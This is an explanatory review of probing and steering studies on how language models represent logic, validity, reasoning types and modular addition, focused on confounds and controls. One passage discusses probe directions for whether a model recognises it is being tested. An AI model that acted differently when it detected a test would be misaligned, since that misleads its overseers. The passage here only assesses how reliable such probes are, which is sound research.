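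Grouping by the model's answers also mixes some plausibility into the validity vector. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracies imply that 67% of the test arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. If a plausible conclusion shifts the hidden state by a vector d, this difference adds about 0.3d to the validity vector. In Qwen3-32B, which has a small content effect, both shares are 51%, so this contribution disappears. The mixing can't explain all of the alignment, because Qwen2.5-32B's vectors remain similar with chain of thought, when the shares are 53% and 49%. But it could make alignment and content effects rise together across models.

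Bertolazzi and colleagues found that, across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity of the vectors went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). The content effect was 0.188 higher with zero-shot prompts than with chain of thought, although the similarity did not differ significantly between the two. Similarity therefore explains at most part of the content effect, because it can't account for why writing out the reasoning removes most of it.

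### What steering along the two directions changed

Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Bertolazzi and colleagues added the validity vector when the model would have answered "invalid", subtracted it when the model would have answered "valid", and counted how often the answer flipped. Steering flipped nearly every answer in late layers and almost none in early layers. The plausibility vector also flipped validity judgements, and the validity vector flipped judgements of truth. In nine of the ten models, this cross-steering flipped more than 75% of answers in at least one layer. In Qwen3-4B it flipped only about half.

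Cross-steering is largely expected given how similar the vectors are. The average states for "valid" and "invalid" are one validity vector apart, so an average example has to move just over half that distance to pass the midpoint. If the plausibility vector has the same length as the validity vector and a cosine of 0.6 with it, adding it moves the example 0.6 of the distance, which is past the midpoint. The experiment confirms that the shared direction affects the answer, but it isn't independent evidence of how the model evaluates an argument.

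These results support the third claim, use, only for a label that determines the answer. The experimenter adds the same vector regardless of the premises, and it flips both correct and incorrect answers. A model that counted the negative premises and a model that worked through the syllogism could both have such a direction, if each ended by choosing between the same two words.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average state in the true-or-false task from the average state in the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at one layer. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 while accuracy barely changed (81.6% to 82.2%). In Qwen3-14B, it fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%.

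Qwen3-14B's improvement may not reflect better reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can seem to repair reasoning while only shifting the distribution of labels. Most of Qwen3-14B's zero-shot errors were valid arguments with implausible conclusions that it called invalid, so a general shift towards "valid" would correct them. If that shift corrected every mistake on valid arguments and caused none on invalid ones, accuracy would be 97.0% and the content effect 0.03, close to the reported values. A fair comparison would be with a vector that only makes "valid" more likely. Bertolazzi and colleagues also picked the layer for its effect on accuracy and bias, which may have made the improvement look larger than it would be on new data.

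### Correct answers that the model does not give

A probe trained on correct answers can give more information about validity than one trained on the model's own answers, particularly when the two differ. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen3.5-9B answered yes-or-no questions about relations such as "in front of" and "behind". For short chains of relations, the model almost always answered "yes", but the best linear probes predicted the correct answer with an AUROC of 1.00. On logically equivalent versions of the questions, the AUROC was 0.92 to 1.00. Linear probes performed worse on more complex problems, although the answer might still have been present in other layers or in a nonlinear form.

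A bad threshold alone can produce this combination. Adding the same constant to every "yes" score can make the model always answer "yes" without changing how its scores rank the questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* likewise suggests that a default answer overwhelms usable information. Chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that the information fails to reach the output. Comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own scores would test whether it does.

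The study also used activation patching on pairs of equivalent questions to which the model gave different answers. Replacing a late hidden state from the variant question with the one from the original question often restored the original answer. In the final layer, a patch at the last token must do this, because the next word depends on the input only through that vector. Late patches thus show where the answer is stored once the model has computed it, but little about how the model derived it. The study tested its probes on only one model family and small datasets.

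A probe for logical validity that works on unfamiliar templates, subjects and types of inference is unlikely to have memorised particular nouns or phrases. But it may still rely on a surface cue that comes from how researchers construct invalid arguments. Suppose they take valid arguments with affirmative conclusions and negate the conclusions to make the invalid versions. The word "not" then marks invalidity in every template, subject and type of inference, so a probe that detects "not" will work on all of them.

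*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a dataset in which this cue could be strong. The dataset contains 600 arguments with 30 logical structures on 20 topics. Each argument has a conclusion that follows and a *foil*, which differs from it by one edit and does not follow. In 527 of the foils, the edit adds or removes a negation. If all the conclusions that follow were affirmative, a probe that rejected every negative conclusion would be right on 94% of the 1,200 candidates. The paper's main evaluation tests the probe on a structure absent from its training data, which would not reveal whether the probe relied on this cue.

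Some of the other foils are much harder to detect from the wording. Twenty-four of them contain the same words as the true conclusion in a different order, for example by swapping which of two components builds and which passes its tests. A classifier that ignores word order scores at chance on these pairs. The paper also includes a task about tracking an ant's position, where the true and false candidates are pairs of coordinates. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500. The same check is easy to run on logical arguments, where a probe given only the conclusion would show whether the wording reveals the answer.

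Another approach is to balance the cue. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) uses arguments from a rule "if A, then B" and a second premise:

| Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes |
| Not A | Not B | No |
| B | A | No |
| Not B | Not A | Yes |

Negation occurs equally often in valid and invalid arguments. The design also varies whether B is itself a negative statement, with 2,680 items for each combination of polarity and validity.

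The validity of these four forms depends on whether the second premise concerns A or B and whether it affirms or denies it. Neither feature alone predicts validity. Together they determine it through the reverse of exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from the two features. If a linear probe separates all four forms on new content, the hidden state must therefore contain some nonlinear combination of the features. Leaving one form out of the probe's training data makes the test harder. A probe trained on the first three rows could learn "valid if the second premise affirms A", and would then get the fourth row wrong. Success on each form when it is left out would be good evidence that the model represents validity itself, at least for conditional arguments. An untrained network can also combine features nonlinearly, so the comparison with random weights is still necessary.

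### Logical form in the differences between successive states

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, compared the paths that hidden states follow through an argument, without training a probe. They had GPT-5 write arguments with 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps. Each structure was written on 20 topics, such as weather and sports, and in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They ran these texts through LLaMA3 8B and five Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters.

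For each step t, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over the step's tokens to obtain a position yₜ. The *velocity* is the difference yₜ − yₜ₋₁. The *curvature* at three successive positions is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through them. They compared sequences with the same logical structure, topic or language, using cosine similarity for positions and velocities and correlation for curvatures. The results for Qwen3 0.6B were typical. The last column is for the same model given the steps in random order.

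| Measure | Same logic | Same topic | Same language | Same logic, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Language clearly affects the positions most, while topic matters only slightly more than logic. About a quarter of the pairs with the same logic also share a language. At a similarity of 0.85, these pairs alone would contribute about 0.2 to the same-logic average of 0.26. For velocity and curvature, logical structure matters more than topic or language.

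Other features of presentation can affect raw hidden states even more strongly. *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence* (2026) gave Qwen3-32B the same logic-circuit problems in 15 formats. The formats formed separate clusters in a t-SNE plot of the last layer, and format accounted for 96.8% of the variance. The paper presents this as evidence against a format-independent representation of logic circuits. That conclusion is too strong, because the remaining 3.2% could encode the logic perfectly, as the rule axis did in the earlier three-axis example.

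Taking differences can reveal such a small component. Suppose that each position is yₜ = c + sₜ, where c depends on the language and topic and stays constant throughout the argument, and sₜ depends on the logical role of the step. Then c cancels, and the velocity is sₜ − sₜ₋₁. If c has length 3, sₜ has length 1 and the vectors are otherwise unrelated, two arguments with the same logic but different content have a position similarity of 0.1 and a velocity similarity of 1. The measured velocity similarity is only 0.17, so most of each difference is still specific to the language, the topic or the exact words of the step.

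The similarity may come from wording rather than logic, because arguments with the same structure probably also share a pattern of connecting words. If one step contains "if" and the next "therefore", the average of the token vectors will change in a similar way whatever the topic. The similarity also appears across languages, which makes exact words a less likely explanation, but multilingual models may give "therefore" and its German translation similar vectors. Computing the same velocities from the input word vectors, and from an untrained model, would show how much of the effect comes from wording.

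Zhou and colleagues treat the shuffled texts as evidence that the logical order matters. However, if they shuffled each text separately, step 5 of one argument no longer corresponds to step 5 of another. Any similarity that depends on matching steps would then disappear, including similarity due to words like "if" and "therefore". A better control would apply the same shuffle to every text with a given structure, which would break the argument but keep the steps aligned. If the similarity remained, it could not depend on each step following from the ones before it.

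The high correlation for curvature could also come from sentence length. Three points at an equal distance d from each other lie on a circle of radius d/√3, so their curvature, √3/d, depends only on that distance. Vectors in high dimensions are often nearly equidistant. Short sentences have fewer tokens to average over, so their positions tend to be noisier and farther from their neighbours. An argument structure that alternates long and short steps could therefore produce a similar curvature profile in every topic and language.

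The study therefore provides some evidence of a pattern independent of content, which the second claim about rules requires. It compares whole arguments and does not identify an operation that takes premises to a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues state that they do not propose a mapping from single inference rules to operations on vectors. Their conclusion that language models internalise logic goes further than this evidence. They also did not intervene on the hidden states or relate the geometry to the accuracy of the models' answers, so the third claim remains untested.

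### Arithmetic steps and intermediate values

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes to recognise eight kinds of reasoning operation, including arithmetic computation, in stretches of text that models produced while writing out a calculation. The probes used the average hidden state over each stretch. In three models, their AUROC was 0.041 to 0.097 higher than that of the best classifier that used only the text.

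This advantage is evidence that the operation is easier to recognise from the hidden states than from the text features. The probe could have this advantage even if the model does not carry out the operation, because hidden states also reflect the preceding text and what the model has learned about language. That information could be enough to beat a simple text classifier. Some operations may also be more common in certain datasets, so the probe could be recognising the dataset.

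The study includes a harder test, with passages whose vocabulary suggests a different operation from the one they contain. The average AUROC was still 0.917 for the five operations with enough examples. All five remained above chance, but arithmetic had the smallest margin, possibly because digits and symbols usually identify a calculation, so the probe's performance drops more when the vocabulary is misleading.

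Detecting a calculation is also different from detecting its result. In "8 × 7 = 56", a probe might detect that the passage is arithmetic, that the operation is multiplication, or that the result is 56. The symbols in the text already reveal the first two. Detecting the result is more informative, provided that the probe reads it from a hidden state before 56 appears in the text, because the model must then have calculated or recalled the product. After that point, the probe may just be detecting a number already in the input.

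Intermediate values allow a stricter test because the model may never write them down. For example, a model might calculate a polynomial in two steps, y = x² + 1 and z = 3y − 2. For x = 4, y is 17 and z is 49. If the model outputs only z, a probe that reads 17 from an earlier hidden state suggests that the model calculated y before z. A natural place to look for such values is in models that reason in latent vectors, passing hidden states instead of words from one step to the next.

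However, this polynomial would be a poor choice. Since y = (z + 2)/3, a linear probe that can read the answer z can also read y, even if the model computed z directly from x. Multiplying y by a second input w, so that z = wy, avoids this problem, because neither z nor w alone determines y and their quotient is not a linear function of them. If x is always a digit from 0 to 9, a probe can also memorise the ten pairs of x and y. Testing on values of x outside the training data prevents this.

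A probe that passes these tests still supports only the first claim, although its label is more demanding than the name of an operation. Supporting the second claim would require showing that, in the original example, the same transformation produces y from x across many inputs. To support the third, a researcher could replace the state for y = 17 with one for y = 26 and check whether the answer changes from 49 to 76.

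There seems to be no published study that probes a pretrained language model for differentiation or integration. Probing for the result would be more useful than probing for the operation, which is easy to detect because the prompt normally contains "differentiate" or the symbol d/dx. For example, the derivative of 3x² + 5x at x = 2 is 17, and a researcher could test whether a probe finds this value before the model writes any of the answer. Including some integrals and plain sums that also equal 17 would keep the probe from relying on the name of the operation.

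## Tests of what clusters and probes are tracking

If every derivative in a dataset came from a physics textbook and every integral from an economics textbook, a probe could distinguish the two operations by detecting which textbook an example came from. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this, because the held-out examples would come from the same two books. Control tasks would also miss it, because they measure how much a probe can memorise, and the difference between the books is a real regularity in the data. To find out what the probe is tracking, a researcher has to vary the suspected confound separately from the rule.

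### Three benchmarks as three kinds of reasoning

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. They labelled each question with the type of reasoning its benchmark is known for.

| Benchmark | Label | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Deductive | Find what must follow from a passage | 4 |
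| ARC-Challenge | Inductive | Answer a science question | 4 |
| αNLI | Abductive | Find the best explanation of two observations | 2 |

Linear probes trained at each layer on the hidden state of the prompt's last token had near-chance accuracy in the early layers, which makes sense because every prompt ended with the same words. Accuracy reached 100% at layer 32 of 40, and a UMAP plot of that layer showed three clearly separated clusters.

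Sahoo and colleagues then used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to predict each hidden state from three features: the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted this prediction from the hidden state and trained the probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They concluded that the separation was "entirely format-driven".

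However, accuracy had to fall to chance whatever the cause of the separation. Every deductive question comes from LogiQA and every LogiQA question counts as deductive, so the benchmark and the label are the same variable. Regressing out the benchmark subtracts the average hidden state of each reasoning type (almost exactly, since the ridge penalty shrinks the averages a little), which leaves all three types with the same average. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) implies that no linear probe can then do better than one that ignores the hidden state. Because the loss is convex, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If all the classes share one average, giving every example the probe's answer at that average does at least as well as using the probe.

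Suppose the hidden states contained no information about format, only a number that was 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Subtracting each benchmark's average would leave 0 everywhere, and the probe would drop to chance, just as it would if the number stood for format. The experiment therefore shows that format and reasoning type cannot be separated in these data, but not that format explains everything. Some trace of reasoning type may also remain after the subtraction, because equal averages only prevent linear probes from working, as in the exclusive-or example.

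Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the benchmark may remove real signal, and they suggest removing only option count and response length. This would be a limited improvement, because only αNLI has two options, so removing option count would still erase the average difference between abduction and the other two types. Response length may partly result from how the model reasons, and if so, removing it would also remove some of what the probe is supposed to find.

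The paper also reports that a classifier that knows only the option count has an accuracy of 33.3%. This figure is probably wrong, because a classifier that answers "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four gets 500 of the 750 questions right, or 66.7%. The probe was still nearly perfect on the 500 questions with four options, however, so the benchmarks also differ in ways other than option count.

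A better argument for the format explanation is that the labels are imprecise. Some ARC questions probably call for deduction or plain recall, and a probe that tracked the reasoning itself would classify those questions differently from their label. Perfect accuracy therefore suggests that this probe identified the benchmark, which is enough to predict every label, although the model may also represent the type of reasoning.

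Sahoo and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that the model reasons the same way on all three benchmarks. First, they matched each written answer to the most similar of three descriptions of reasoning types, and the match agreed with the label 42.5% of the time. They consider this close to chance (33.3%), but with 750 answers it is about five standard errors higher. They state in their methods section that agreement significantly above chance would indicate that the model adapts its strategy.

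The second is a steering experiment on at most 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Adding the difference between the average representations of two reasoning types corrected 40.0% of the answers, while 20 random directions of the same length corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, which gives p = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The test is weak because the gap is only about one answer on 15 questions, and with 20 random directions p could fall below 0.05 only if the real direction beat all of them. Corrected answers are also a poor measure of reasoning type, since a vector that switched the model from abduction to deduction would not necessarily correct its mistakes. The random directions are still a valuable control, because correcting 40% of the errors would look impressive without them.

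Questions that share their format and vocabulary would be much more informative. The philosopher C. S. Peirce illustrated the three types of reasoning with the same three sentences:

| Type | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans from this bag are white. |
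| Abduction | All the beans from this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Only the roles of the sentences differ, and these roles are what define the three types.

### Equally accurate probes that track different things

A confound need not coincide with the label to affect a probe. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, considers a target T and a *nuisance* N, an attribute that is distinct from the target but may be correlated with it. Let T be 1 for differentiation and 0 for integration, and let N be 1 for physics and 0 for economics. One probe gives the score T and another gives T + αN, with α = 0.5 in this table:

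| Operation | Subject | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Economics | 0 | 0 |
| Integration | Physics | 0 | 0.5 |
| Differentiation | Economics | 1 | 1 |
| Differentiation | Physics | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every derivative above every integral, so both have an AUROC of 1. The same is true for any α between 0 and 1. But only the second score changes when the subject changes and the operation stays the same.

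Klein tested how much real probes differ in this respect, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In restaurant reviews, for example, the target was the customer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. Klein trained several kinds of linear probe on data in which the nuisance matched the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of the examples, then ran them on pairs of texts that were meant to differ only in the nuisance. Crowd workers had written the edited restaurant reviews, and a language model wrote the other edits. Klein used two language models to check whether each edit had left the target unchanged. *Nuisance sensitivity* is the average change in the probe's score between the paired texts, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edits have no net effect, and a value of 1 means they move the score as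 much as a change of target would.

The table shows results for training data with a 90% match. The ranges include only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's.

| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
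| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

Changing the person's gender might barely affect the score of one "surgeon or nurse" probe but move the score of another, equally accurate probe almost halfway toward the other occupation. Replacing neutral words with synonyms hardly changed the scores, so the probes were not reacting to just any edit.

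A simple model explains why correlated training data have this effect. Suppose each hidden state is Tt + Nn plus noise, where t and n are vectors for the target and the nuisance. If N matches T in a share ρ of the examples, and both values of T are equally common, a difference-of-means probe has the weights

w = t + (2ρ − 1)n

At ρ = 0.9 this is t + 0.8n. If t and n have the same length and are at right angles, the probe's nuisance sensitivity is 0.8. At ρ = 0.5 the second term and the sensitivity are both 0.

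In Klein's experiments, training on data with a 50% match likewise removed most of the effect. The average shift of the most accurate probes stayed within ±0.08 for gender, negation and first person, but still reached 0.28 in Qwen for restaurant reviews. Here the directions for service and food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so even a probe with weights t responds to the food.

The correlation in the probe's training data affected the results more than the correlation in ordinary text. Customers refer to themselves about equally often in positive and negative product reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. Yet after training with a 90% match, the probes were typically more sensitive to first person (0.12–0.17) than to negation (0.05–0.06). Research on rules can usually avoid this problem, because the researcher generates the data and can remove such correlations.

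When balanced data are unavailable, researchers can use AUROC on examples where the nuisance and the target disagree to help choose among probes. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, this lowered sensitivity to the nuisance from 0.69 to 0.54 and reduced AUROC by only 0.012. But researchers must first identify the nuisance, and a probe that is insensitive to one nuisance may be sensitive to another.

### A direction for reasoning, or for numbers

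Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average hidden state for memory questions from the average for reasoning questions. They argue that the resulting direction governs whether a model reasons or recalls. Four of their five sources each fall entirely into one category. GSM8K and MGSM, which contain school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, count as reasoning. PopQA, which asks for facts, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam benchmark count as memory. Comparing these datasets has the same flaw as comparing LogiQA, ARC and αNLI.

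The fifth source, MMLU-Pro, supplies questions of both kinds. GPT-4o scored each question from 0 to 1, and those above 0.5 counted as reasoning. However, GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 if the question contained numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, so a question with a number and one calculation gets 0.8. One worked example in the instructions is a legal question that scores only 0.35, although it requires several steps of reasoning according to the accompanying analysis. The direction may therefore track whether a question involves calculation. Three members of the team also scored 100 questions and largely agreed with GPT-4o, but they used the same instructions, so their agreement does not show that the scores measure reasoning.

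Hong and colleagues point out that the direction separates reasoning questions from memory questions across languages, subjects and formats. It is therefore unlikely to depend on particular words, but it could still track quantities, which mathematics problems contain in every language. Their two published examples of memory questions on the wrong side of the boundary also fit this explanation. One asks for the speed of a 4G network, and the other asks how fast a sound travels if its frequency rises from f to 4f. A better test would include syllogisms, which require reasoning without numbers, and questions about dates, which require recall and involve numbers.

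Steering adds some evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. Hong and colleagues added the direction for reasoning questions and subtracted it for memory questions, tuning the strength on validation data. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points. They report no comparison with random directions. But when they varied the strength, adding the direction helped on GSM8K and a version with altered numbers, and subtracting it helped on the memory questions from MMLU-Pro. A vector that merely disturbed the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern. The result supports the claim that the model uses the direction, but not that the direction represents reasoning in general, because both reasoning datasets in that comparison consist of arithmetic problems.

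Hong and colleagues also steered LLaMA3-8B on 184 questions that lay on the wrong side of the boundary and had been answered incorrectly. Accuracy rose from 0 to 21%, but it could not have fallen because they had selected only wrong answers. In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, random directions corrected almost a third of the errors. Chance corrections should be rarer on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, but measuring how rare would require a control with random directions.

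### Directions that depend on the prompt

Difference-of-means directions can also depend heavily on how the researcher words the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions meant to indicate whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks after each introduction. Directions computed from the same pair on different tasks had an average cosine similarity of 0.9995, while the average for directions from different pairs was 0.37.

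The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems because both sides of a pair contain the same tasks. Subtracting the averages largely cancels the tasks and leaves the effect of the introductions. New tasks with the same introductions will therefore give nearly the same direction, even if that direction has little to do with recognising tests.

The choice of introductions could also reverse the apparent effect of model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Four models are few, but the slopes were similar when Noël split the evaluation items into halves, so chance differences between items do not explain the range. The evaluation items were also easy to separate by wording, since a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993.

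A direction computed from "Differentiate the following" and "Integrate the following" could reflect the wording of those instructions just as easily as the operations they name. Researchers can check by recomputing the direction from differently worded instructions for the same operations and comparing the results.

### Crossing rules with content and wording

In a *crossed design*, every rule occurs equally often with every topic, template and length. For calculus, a researcher could combine two operations with five topics, four templates and two lengths. Each topic would have its own functions, such as sines for vibrations and exponentials for interest. With 20 examples for each of the 80 combinations, the dataset would have 1,600 examples.

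The researcher trains the probe on four topics in three templates (960 examples) and tests it on the fifth topic in the fourth template (80 examples). Repeating this for every choice of topic and template tests each example once. The probe should be more accurate than two baselines that use the same splits, a classifier trained only on word counts and a probe on an untrained model. Changing only the topic or only the template of a test example then shows how strongly the probe's score depends on each.

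*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used a similar test. Models had to choose "left" or "right" for invented words such as "baf", under a hidden rule that sometimes reversed all the correct answers. Zeng and Wang trained linear classifiers on some combinations of rule, response and reward and tested them on others. They also checked whether a variable's direction was parallel across combinations. They found structure that generalized across combinations in sessions where the model adapted to the reversed rule after a single error. For calculus, the corresponding check is to compute the direction from integration to differentiation separately for each topic and template, then compare them.

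Crossing templates with operations also makes regressing out format informative. Each template contains both operations equally often, so subtracting the template's average preserves the difference between the operations. If a probe then falls to chance, the researcher learns something about the hidden states that the three-benchmark study could not show.

Some cues come from the operation itself and need separate attention. Derivatives of polynomials are often shorter than their integrals, for instance, in every topic and template. When the text shows a function and its result, the researcher can choose examples that balance such cues:

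| Function | Result | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 sin u | 8 cos u | Differentiation |
| 8 cos u | −8 sin u | Differentiation |
| 8 sin u | −8 cos u | Integration |
| 8 cos u | 8 sin u | Integration |

Each function occurs once with each operation, and so does the minus sign, so neither predicts the operation by itself. Together they determine it, but only through an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two features.

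Syllogisms need a slightly different design because their form determines whether they are valid, so validity cannot be varied independently of form. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a set of 960 syllogisms that balances validity against believability. This prevents a probe from using believability to predict validity, but it could still use the number of negative premises. Pairing valid and invalid forms that contain the same words removes both cues. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" is valid, while "All B are A, all B are C, so all A are C" is not, and no method that ignores word order can distinguish them. Using invented nouns ensures that swapping A and B does not turn a true premise into a false one.

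The researcher then holds out whole forms as well as whole sets of nouns. Bertolazzi and colleagues' data would already allow this, since it pairs each of the 64 combinations of premises with each of ten sets of terms.

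## Interventions that test whether the structure is used

A probe can be accurate across topics, templates and argument forms even if it reads a direction that the rest of the model does not use. To test whether the model uses the structure, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as it would if the rule itself had changed. They usually add a vector (steering), copy in a hidden state from another input (activation patching) or remove a direction (erasure).

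### How the interventions work

A steering experiment has four steps:

1. Choose a layer, a token and a vector v, such as the average hidden state for "integrate" prompts minus the average for "differentiate" prompts.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and replace the hidden state h at that point with h + αv, where α sets the strength.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and compare the output with the normal one.
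4. Repeat with −v and with random vectors of the same length.

On the prompt "Differentiate u³", the steered model should answer u⁴/4 instead of 3u². If it does, and random vectors rarely have this effect, the output depends on something along v, which may only be a label that selects the answer, as in the steering of validity judgements.

Activation patching needs a pair of inputs, for example "Differentiate u³" (clean) and "Integrate u³" (corrupted). The researcher runs the model on both, then runs it on the corrupted input again with one hidden state copied from the clean run. Let δ be the score of the clean answer minus the score of the corrupted answer. A common measure of the effect is

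S = (δ_patched − δ_corrupted) / (δ_clean − δ_corrupted)

If δ is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, S is 4.5/6 = 0.75, so patching this one state restores three quarters of the difference. The copied state comes from a real input, so it is more natural than a steered one, but it carries everything that differs between the two inputs. The inputs should therefore differ only in the property of interest.

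Erasure removes the component of h along a unit vector v:

h′ = h − (vᵀh)v

If removing the component along v worsens the model's performance more than removing a random direction does, the model was using something along v. A component of exactly zero can itself be unusual, so many researchers instead set the component, or the output of a whole part of the network, to its average over many inputs. This is called mean ablation.

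An intervention can have no effect even when the model uses the label. The researcher may have intervened too weakly, at a token that later layers don't use, or after the layers that read the label. The model may also store the label twice. Suppose the operation shifts two coordinates of the hidden state by 1 each, and random variation has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The best linear probe gives the second coordinate 100 times as much weight. If the later layers read only the first coordinate, steering along the probe's weights does almost nothing, and erasing that direction leaves the first coordinate nearly intact. Patching the whole state would reveal that the model uses the label.

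A positive result can mislead when the intervention creates a hidden state that no real text would produce. The later layers were never trained on such states, so their response may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Warning signs are garbled output, similar effects from v and −v, and similar effects from random vectors.

### One addition as a rotation

The best example of a plotted shape that led to a tested algorithm comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network first memorised these pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000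 passes through the training pairs.

The vectors the network learned for the numbers 0 to 112 were periodic. A Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves, showed substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113, so the numbers lie on a circle when plotted on the right plane.

An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how a network can add on such a circle. Each hour is 30°, so 9 sits at 270° and 5 at 150°. The network has the cosine and sine of each angle, (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It combines them with the formulas for the sum of two angles:

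cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. This is the correct answer, since 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 on a clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and this point. The score is 1 for the correct answer 2, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side.

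With 113 possible answers, a single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is just short of a full turn of 113. Summed with equal weights over the five frequencies the network used (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the cosines total about 1.4 for that wrong answer and 5 for the correct one.

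Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the network's MLP layer that matched the predicted cosines and sines of a + b at the five frequencies, with 93–98% of the variance explained. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five predicted cosines, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

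These results support all three claims about rules. For a fixed b, adding b is the same rotation for every a, even when the network never saw the pair (a, b) in training. The network also depends on the frequencies that carry this rotation. The algorithm is closely related to the toy code for calculus, where differentiation is a quarter turn. However, this network is tiny and only does addition. Every number occurred in its training data, so the test covers new combinations of symbols but not new symbols.

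### The same circle with a different algorithm

A circular plot of the number vectors would not have been enough to identify this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues described networks with similar circular embeddings that compute the sum differently. They called the rotation method the Clock and the alternative the Pizza. The Pizza method starts from the average of the two number vectors, which is the midpoint between two points on the circle:

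½(cos a + cos b, sin a + sin b) = cos((a − b)/2) · (cos((a + b)/2), sin((a + b)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives their sum, 14, or 2 o'clock. Other pairs that add up to 2, such as 1 + 1 and 11 + 3, have midpoints on the same line through the centre, on either side of it. A network can therefore work out the sum from the line that the midpoint falls on, without multiplying a cosine of one number by a cosine of the other. This method fails for opposite numbers, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The network then has to rely on other frequencies, at which the two numbers are not opposite.

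Training settings can determine which method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing these settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention can also learn algorithms that do not rely on trigonometric identities.

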